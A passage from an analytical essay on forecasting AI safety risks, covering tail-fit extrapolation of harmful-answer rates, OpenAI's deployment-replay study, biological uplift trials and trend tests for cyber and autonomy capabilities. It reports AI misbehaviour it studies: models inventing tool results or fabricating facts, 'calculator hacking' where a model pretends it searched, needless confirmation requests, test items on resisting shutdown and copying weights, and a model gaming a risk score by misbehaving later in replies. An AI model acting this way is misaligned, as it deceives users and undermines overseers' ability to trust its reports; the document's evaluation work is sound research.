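| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.91 | 67% |

The same line gives two other forecasts. The first is the share of queries whose chance of producing the behaviour exceeds some threshold. Here, about one query in 47 million would produce it more often than not. The second is the expected number of harmful answers when each query is answered once. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1% would produce about five harmful answers, but a test of 1,000 queries would catch one only about 5% of the time.

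### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tuned only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries for each question. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, but a real answer could word the same information in many ways.

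Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying its own weights or data elsewhere, under about 100,000 different system prompts. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives a model. A multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real tools.

The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries. Most forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000, with some up to 500,000. The rival method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors:

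| Forecast | Error of the tail fit | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
| Multiple choice: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Multiple choice: share of prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The tail fit was clearly better, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 47. According to Jones and colleagues, 72% of the forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten. If so, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. These misses were mostly among tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The tail fit was also less likely to understate the risk, as its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared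 with 72% for the bell curve.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. In cases where a deployment query passed 50% but no test query had, they had forecast this 75% of the time. As with the lake indicators, the value of such a warning depends not only on this hit rate but also on how often the method gives a warning when no deployment query passes 50%.

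The extrapolations covered up to three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion covers six, and over that range a slight bend in the tail could make the forecast much less accurate.

### What a risky query adds to the estimate

A query with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer (its elicitation probability) is a precursor even if every observed answer was a refusal. Reactor analysts could only estimate how close a near miss had come to core damage, and they disagreed widely, but a developer can measure a query's elicitation probability by sending the query to the model many times. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of harmful answers, just as the NRC added up its event scores.

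Suppose the developer in the example also tested the previous version of its model on the same 1,000 queries. For that version, the line put one query in 100 above 0.01% and one in 1,000 above 0.1%. Its riskiest 1% of queries would then produce about 0.54 harmful answers per 100,000, compared with 5.0 for the new version, so the multiplier is about nine. A test with one answer per query would hardly have distinguished the two versions, because the old one had about a 99.5% chance of passing and the new one about 95%.

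The developer should not apply the full ninefold increase if it had good reason to expect the versions to be similar, because the method's errors are often larger than that. Using the same queries for both versions should cancel some of the error. The multiplier also applies only to how often the model gives harmful answers. The escalation probability, which is how often a harmful answer leads to harm, has to be estimated separately because resampling cannot measure it.

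Measuring a probability as low as 0.01% takes tens of thousands of answers to each query if the developer simply keeps asking. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make a less safe copy, draw answers from the copy, and correct for the difference:

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The sum runs over k sampled answers. The term h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, p is the answer's probability under the real model, and q is its probability under the copy. A harmful answer that is a hundred times as likely under the copy as under the real model therefore counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a query can change its probability of eliciting a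 harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one query is a poor guide to similar queries. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes a different approach to saving effort, using a shallow first round of testing to choose which prompts to sample again.

### When use changes after release

The forecast assumes that queries in deployment come from the same mix as the test queries. Suppose risky queries become ten times as common after release, perhaps because the model gains a tool that attracts a different kind of user. The forecast for 100,000 queries then equals the old forecast for a million, and the highest expected elicitation probability in the example rises from 13% to 26%. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a developer who can bound the increase can allow for it by running the forecast for a proportionally larger deployment.

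That limit is hard to know in advance. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two mixes of queries can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference while their riskiest queries are arbitrarily far apart. Test queries that resemble real ones overall may therefore still misrepresent the riskiest real queries.

The line must also stay straight beyond the last test query. A rare kind of query might make up one in 10,000 queries and produce a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 90% chance of missing this kind, and the ten highest scores would then come only from other queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about ten of this kind, which would produce about five harmful answers and double the total in the example.

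This problem occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They had split the prompts at random, so a change in use could not explain the error. Their analysis shows that ordinary sampling noise usually makes such forecasts slightly too high, while a rare kind of risky prompt makes them too low. The mild overestimates that Jones and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to forecasts for more varied prompts.

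Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its rare behaviour is easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also made the worst failures milder. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by misbehaving later in its reply, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

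The last assumption is that users do not adapt. The forecast treats each query as an independent draw, but a person who wants a harmful answer can repeat the query that came closest. Someone who finds a query with an elicitation probability of 1% and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and can then share the query. If a test of 1,000 queries includes one with a 1% elicitation probability, that query may already be enough for a determined attacker, and the developer learns little from extrapolating to a billion independent queries.

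### Forecasts checked against real deployments

Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts only with larger test sets, but OpenAI has since compared forecasts with what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Replayed conversations give a model few clues that it is being tested. Automated graders counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies, then counted them again in real conversations after release. The nine misalignment categories refine ones that OpenAI researchers published in December 2025 in an earlier account of testing on production conversations.

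This method does not extrapolate. It estimates the rates of behaviours common enough to show up in the sample. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Predicted multiplier | Actual multiplier |
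|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
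| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.15 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A developer who trusted the simulation would have cut their estimated rate of this behaviour to about a seventh of its previous value, just before the actual rate tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median prediction error of a factor of 1.5. This is less impressive than it sounds because most rates changed little between models. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply a median error of about a factor of 1.5 both for the simulation and for a forecast of no change. The formal comparison also found no overall advantage for the simulation over the no-change forecast.

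The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed, beating the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody can identify those behaviours before release, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the no-change forecast will look poor. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16. Among the 13 larger changes, the simulation was correct on 12 and the older tests on seven.

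OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. According to Williams and colleagues, the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and revised ones on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, which reduced the simulation's advantage. The revised forecasts are still a fair test of the method, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

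Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors to the simulation. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any mismatch had to come from differences between the simulated and real settings, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least between successive models a few months apart.

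Some of this error cancels if a developer simulates both the old model and the new one and compares the results. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which predicts almost no change. The observed rate rose by 13% from 56.0. Comparing the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 with the observed rate for GPT-5.2 would have predicted a fall of a third. The NRC's precursor counts had the same problem when it changed its models between one year and the next.

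Williams and colleagues also found that a behaviour's rate typically varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing its system prompts during those weeks, which could account for some of the variation. Whatever the cause, a developer who takes last month's rate as the norm may mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a change in the model. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

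Replay is harder for agents because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the second model had access to the original code and records of past tool calls, a third model could not reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones. This suggests the simulation is realistic, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of predicted and observed rates for a newly released agent.

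Replayed conversations also contain only what people said to the old model, so they miss requests from any new uses people find for a more capable one. Outside evaluators cannot see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat dataset instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still close enough to catch a large change in a common behaviour.

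The method cannot measure rare failures directly, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would still occur 5,000 times a day. To estimate rarer behaviours, a developer could measure how likely each replayed conversation is to elicit the behaviour and fit the tail of that distribution, or oversample risky conversations and correct for the bias, as Williams and colleagues propose. Both approaches would start from a realistic mix of queries, but neither would help with a failure that depends on a new ability if no old conversation would lead the model to use it.

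## Warnings about biological misuse and the trial that tested them

OpenAI could check its simulated rates by counting misbehaviour again after each release. AI developers can't safely check a forecast of biological attacks that way, because a single attack could be a catastrophe. They instead test a model's *uplift*, which is how much it improves a person's chance of success compared with other tools such as the internet. In 2025 such tests led Anthropic and OpenAI to tighten their safeguards. A laboratory trial that summer then measured how much models of the same generation helped beginners.

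### Two precautionary decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections than its earlier models had. The company's policy requires ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy also requires ASL-3 when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold.

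In the most direct test, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than Opus 4, scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had treated ratios up to 2.8 as acceptable and ratios of 5 or more as a significant additional risk.

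Opus 4 was therefore below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. I think that was right. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points, and if that is a 95% margin, the true ratio could be between about 1.4 and 4.4. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Results on the other tests were mixed. On one of two long multi-step tasks, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and on the other it scored in the uncertain range. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the threshold of 27. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

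Anthropic called the step precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 needed the protections, and it said it might remove them later. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how the company had got from its tests to this decision. Part of the answer is that Anthropic had decided, after releasing its previous model, to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. A step planned in advance would have happened whether or not the model was dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Outsiders therefore had very little reason to update on the announcement, though they had good reason to update on the test scores.

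OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. It treated the model as "High" in biology, a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. OpenAI applied the label because the model was slightly better than earlier models that the company already considered close to the threshold.

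Some of the evidence came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It picked ten very hard questions that o3, OpenAI's earlier model, usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. A model no better than o3 would do that well at most 5% of the time. But on 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, the agent did no better than o3. Seven outside experts also tried the agent for three to five hours each. They expected that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and warned that the agent's errors could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

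OpenAI argued that several small increases can add up to push a model past the threshold. If each release raised the risk by 10%, none would look alarming compared with the one before it, but seven releases would nearly double the risk. A developer can detect this by comparing every model with a fixed reference point. Anthropic, for example, measures uplift against the tools available in 2023.

### When almost every model passes

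A capability test works like a medical test for a disease. Its *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that pass, where passing means showing the worrying ability. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless models that fail. The likelihood ratio of a pass is

sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

As models improve, harmless ones start to pass too, and the ratio falls towards 1. Suppose a developer gives a new model a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing it. With invented pass rates, the same test loses its value like this:

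| Age of the test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Ageing | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Saturated | 99.5% | 95% | 1.05 | 5.2% | 0.5% |

A pass on the saturated test raises the estimate from 5% to 5.2%. A fail would still be very reassuring, but new models rarely fail.

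Two virology tests had reached this stage by mid-2025. Every model, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40% on OpenAI's test. On Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average, although Anthropic had judged that it did not need ASL-3. A developer can still learn something by writing harder questions, or by using the score itself instead of a pass mark. Anthropic's planning exercise still separated its models, with ratios of 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

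The "High" label is now close to saturated as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card applies it to the next model, with the same admission that there was no definitive evidence, and the *GPT-5.6 August Update* applies it to both models released that day. An observer who gave the label a 95% chance beforehand can raise a risk estimate by a factor of at most 1.05 after learning of it. OpenAI may be right that all of these models belong above the threshold, but readers can no longer tell from the label which of them raised the risk.

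### What happened in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind both decisions, that good scores on written tests translate into practical help for novices. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included Opus 4 and o3, ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

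Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that represented some of the practical skills needed for biological misuse. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share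 of people reached the step with models than without them.

The trial makes a large benefit to novices unlikely, at least on a single task and with those models. The upper end of the interval is just above the 2.53 from Anthropic's planning exercise, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The planning exercise also compared average marks, whereas the trial compared success rates. But the laboratory trial's best estimate is much smaller, and Anthropic had itself warned that written exercises are substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios.

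Nine completions in total is very little data. According to Hong and colleagues, if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A negative result would therefore occur about 64% of the time if models doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if they had no effect, so it favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. For tripled odds, the chance of detection is 73% and the ratio is 3.5.

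The counts are slightly stronger evidence than the negative result alone, because the group with models did a little worse. Given nine completions, a split of four with models and five without is about 2.4 times as probable if models had no effect as it would be if they doubled the odds.

The trial is stronger evidence against the forecasts made before it. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with models to finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of people without them. The observed results are 4.7 times as probable if models had no effect as if they had an effect that large. Someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should now give the forecasters' figure about an 18% chance of being right. The forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed with the internet alone, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI.

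Hong and colleagues list several reasons not to treat their result as a worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. However, participants who used the models more did not do better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. More capable models have also come out since the trial, whose newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the final week, in August 2025.

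### From uplift to risk

Suppose the figure of 1.4 is correct. To see what it does to the risk of an attack, a developer needs a model of the whole path to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the formula

risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year, which equals the number of people who want to attack multiplied by the average number of attempts each makes. P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, which is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. H is the expected harm from a success. The laboratory trial provides evidence about some of the steps in P but almost none about N or H.

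If every attempt must pass through one step, and a model makes success at that step 1.4 times as likely, then P rises by a factor of 1.4. Usually the increase will be smaller. One reason is that a step may have several routes, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats such a step as complete if any of them works. Take an invented attack with four steps, whose chances of success are 50%, 44%, 20% and 5%. P is 0.22%. The 44% comes from two independent routes with chances of 20% and 30%:

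1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44

If a model raises the first route's chance of success from 20% to 28%, the chance of completing the step rises only to 49.6%, and P rises by a factor of 1.13. If only half of attackers use the model, perhaps because safeguards stop the rest, the average multiplier is 1.06. The people who complete the step only because of the model are probably less skilled than the others, so a smaller share of them will complete the later steps, which would lower the multiplier further.

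Uplift can also compound. If the model multiplied the chance of success at one step by 1.4, the result would not look alarming in a test, but the same increase at all four steps would multiply P by 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. If the model also encouraged 50% more attempts, the total risk would rise by a factor of about 5.8.

The trial found no sign of compounding. If the benefit on a typical task had multiplied across the three core tasks, completions of all three would have risen by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimated a factor of 1.32, though with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that the few people who can complete all three tasks are able enough to need little help. Models also helped less with some tasks than with others, which a single estimate for a "typical" task doesn't show.

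*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that even very large uplift on steps that depend on information may not substantially raise P while the physical steps remain very difficult. That is true of the absolute probability, since a fivefold increase in a one-in-a-million chance brings it only to five in a million. But the risk has still risen fivefold, which matters if H is large enough.

Developers rarely have trial data for each step of an attack, so they rely on judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks the estimator to imagine a model that can do a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The estimator then gives the probability that a certain kind of attacker would complete a step with that model and without it, along with a minimum and a maximum. This converts a test score into a probability that a risk model can use, but that probability is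 still an opinion. When the reactor industry and the NRC's analysts made similar judgements about the Rancho Seco failure, their estimates differed by a factor of about 700.

The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges, with moderate confidence, that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the rate of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and their success rate. It calls greater severity a realistic possibility. A trial that recruits and pays its participants can't measure whether models would tempt more people to try. In Hong and colleagues' data, a larger share of the people with models got started on the tasks, which is a small hint that models might.

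### People who already have expertise

The trial tested only novices. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 stated that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, which is the ability to substitute for the scarce experts such work requires, but it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It put the catastrophic risk from novel weapons at "low, but higher than for any previous model".

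This does not contradict the trial, because Mythos 5 is a year newer and the users Anthropic has in mind are very different. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent likewise thought it would most help people with laboratory experience. People with more expertise also got more out of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's chemistry tests.

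The effect on total risk depends on how much of it came from each group to begin with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a success by either group does the same harm:

| Group | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successes per year | Successes per year with 1.4 times uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| Well-resourced teams | 0.1 | 4% | 0.004 | 0.0056 |

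The total is 0.005 successes per year. If only the novices get the uplift, the total rises by 8%. If only the well-resourced teams get it, the total rises by 32%. On these figures, even a perfect trial of novices would measure the uplift for a group that accounts for only a fifth of the original risk. If novices made a hundred times as many attempts, their uplift would matter far more than the teams'.

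The evidence about experts is also weaker than the evidence about novices. In Anthropic's strongest test on novel weapons, six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This would happen one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's interpretation. But all six teams had the model, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how far behind the non-specialists would have been without it.

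## Cyber and autonomy tests in 2026: a jump or a steeper trend

Trials of biological uplift are slow and expensive, so there are few results to compare. Hacking and programming tests are cheaper to repeat, because evaluators can give every new model the same tasks and mark the answers automatically. The scores form a trend over several years, and a developer can check whether the latest model scored above it.

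In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) recent estimates of the trend in hacking ability, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*. AISI added that it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. An isolated jump would raise the danger but leave it growing at the old pace, while a faster trend would keep widening the gap between the danger and what people had planned for.

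### Two records of progress

AISI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, both measure a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, though it may need only minutes.

AISI tests models on finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and its main measure is the 80% time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

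METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, with some machine learning and cybersecurity. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-tested older models on an enlarged set of tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
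| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The pace of this trend depends heavily on where it starts. The last column below projects forward from Opus 4.5 to April 2026:

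| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 8.6 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 10.9 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15.2 hours |

Mythos Preview was almost twice as capable as the trend since 2019 predicted, but in line with the trend since 2024. The choice of trend also mattered for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a January 2026 forecast, based mainly on the slower trend, with a median time horizon of 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year. A month later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with ten months of the year left.

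### Measuring the surprise

A projection needs a margin of error before anyone can call a result surprising. A *prediction interval* is the range in which the next model should fall, with a stated probability, if the trend continues. An analyst can calculate it in four steps:

1. Take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that one unit is one doubling and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line.
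2. Fit a line to the earlier models only. Including the new model would pull the line towards it and hide part of the surprise.
3. Measure s, the typical distance of the earlier models from the line, and calculate the prediction error for a new model at date x:

   error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

4. Divide the distance between the new result and the line by this error.

The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line. The other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows with the distance between x and x̄, the average date of the n earlier models. For a 95% interval, the analyst multiplies the error by a number from Student's t distribution that is larger when there are fewer models.

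Fitting a line to the five models from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 90 days and an s of 0.47 doublings. The line predicts a horizon of 13 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 3.3 to 52 hours, so the measured 12 hours was almost exactly on trend. After Opus 4.6 is added to the fit, the prediction for Mythos Preview is 20 hours, with an interval from 7.4 to 54 hours, so the measured value of 16 hours or more was unsurprising. A correction METR made in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

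These intervals are wide because six models are too few to estimate a trend precisely. A model could have been 2.7 times better than the trend line and still have fallen within the interval.

AISI's result was more surprising. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 40 minutes by April 2026.

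The gap between 40 minutes and eight hours overstates the surprise, because a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes can still complete some much longer tasks. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as METR found for Opus 4.6, it would complete nearly half of all eight-hour tasks. The chance of solving all six would be about 1% if the tasks were independent, and higher if they required similar skills. The result is still surprising, but would be much less so if Sonnet 4.5 had started below the trend.

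### The cost of looking for a break

AISI had estimated its 4.7-month trend before either model arrived, so it was not searching for a break. An analyst who searches several series for a break needs to correct for the number tested. If ten unrelated series are all on trend, the chance that at least one fails a 5% test is about 40%.

The same problem arises within one series when nobody knows the date of the break in advance. A *change-point test* compares the errors left by a single straight line with those left by a line that bends at a certain date. On the seven models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, a single line has a doubling time of 131 days and leaves a total squared error of 4.60. If the line bends at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the doubling time falls from 524 days to 88, and the error drops to 0.79. The test statistic is

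F = (4.60 − 0.79) / (0.79 / 4) = 19

The 4 is the number of models minus the three settings of the bent line. If the trend had not changed, an F this large would occur about 1.2% of the time at a date the analyst chose beforehand. But the bend could have been at any of five releases, and May 2024 fits best. Multiplying 1.2% by five gives 6%, which slightly overcorrects because neighbouring dates give similar results. With only seven models, even a bend that looks obvious is only moderately good evidence.

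This helps explain why people were slow to accept that progress had accelerated in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned a possible speed-up, but only six data points supported it. That August, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was only somewhat faster than before. By the time METR published its 89-day figure in January 2026, horizons had doubled about seven times since the acceleration began.

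*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found an acceleration on three other measures of AI progress but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so that result is weak evidence that the pace stayed the same.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, can pick up a run of modest surprises. After each new result, the analyst updates a running total:

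new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − 0.5)

The surprise is the result of step 4 above, and subtracting 0.5 from each one stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. Surprises of 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6 give totals of 1.0, 1.7, 2.0 and 3.1, which would trip an alarm set at 3 even though none of the four surprises would be remarkable alone.

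A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. These averages assume independent, normally distributed surprises:

| Threshold | Results between false alarms | Results needed to detect a lasting rise of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |

A factory may collect eight measurements in an hour, but METR's January table has only four record-setting models from 2025, so at that rate eight results would take two years. Anyone who needs an answer sooner must use a lower threshold and accept more false alarms, which is reasonable if the response to an alarm is easy to carry out, such as running more tests.

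A steeper trend is easier to detect than a jump that lifts all later models by the same amount, because the gap above the old trend line grows with each model. If the doubling time fell from 90 days to 45, new models would pull ahead of the old line by one more doubling every 90 days, which is about twice the usual scatter around that line. With one record-setting model per quarter, a chart with a threshold of 4 would signal a change at about the second model. This works only if the analyst keeps comparing new models with the old line, because refitting the line after every release makes each new model look normal.

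### A test with too few hard tasks

These methods assume that the test measures every model in the same way, which was no longer true by 2026. METR's and AISI's tests were both approaching saturation, and the virology tests had reached it by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that a good model and an extremely good one both score 100% on a saturated test.

METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The curve that METR fits to each model shows why. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

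P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

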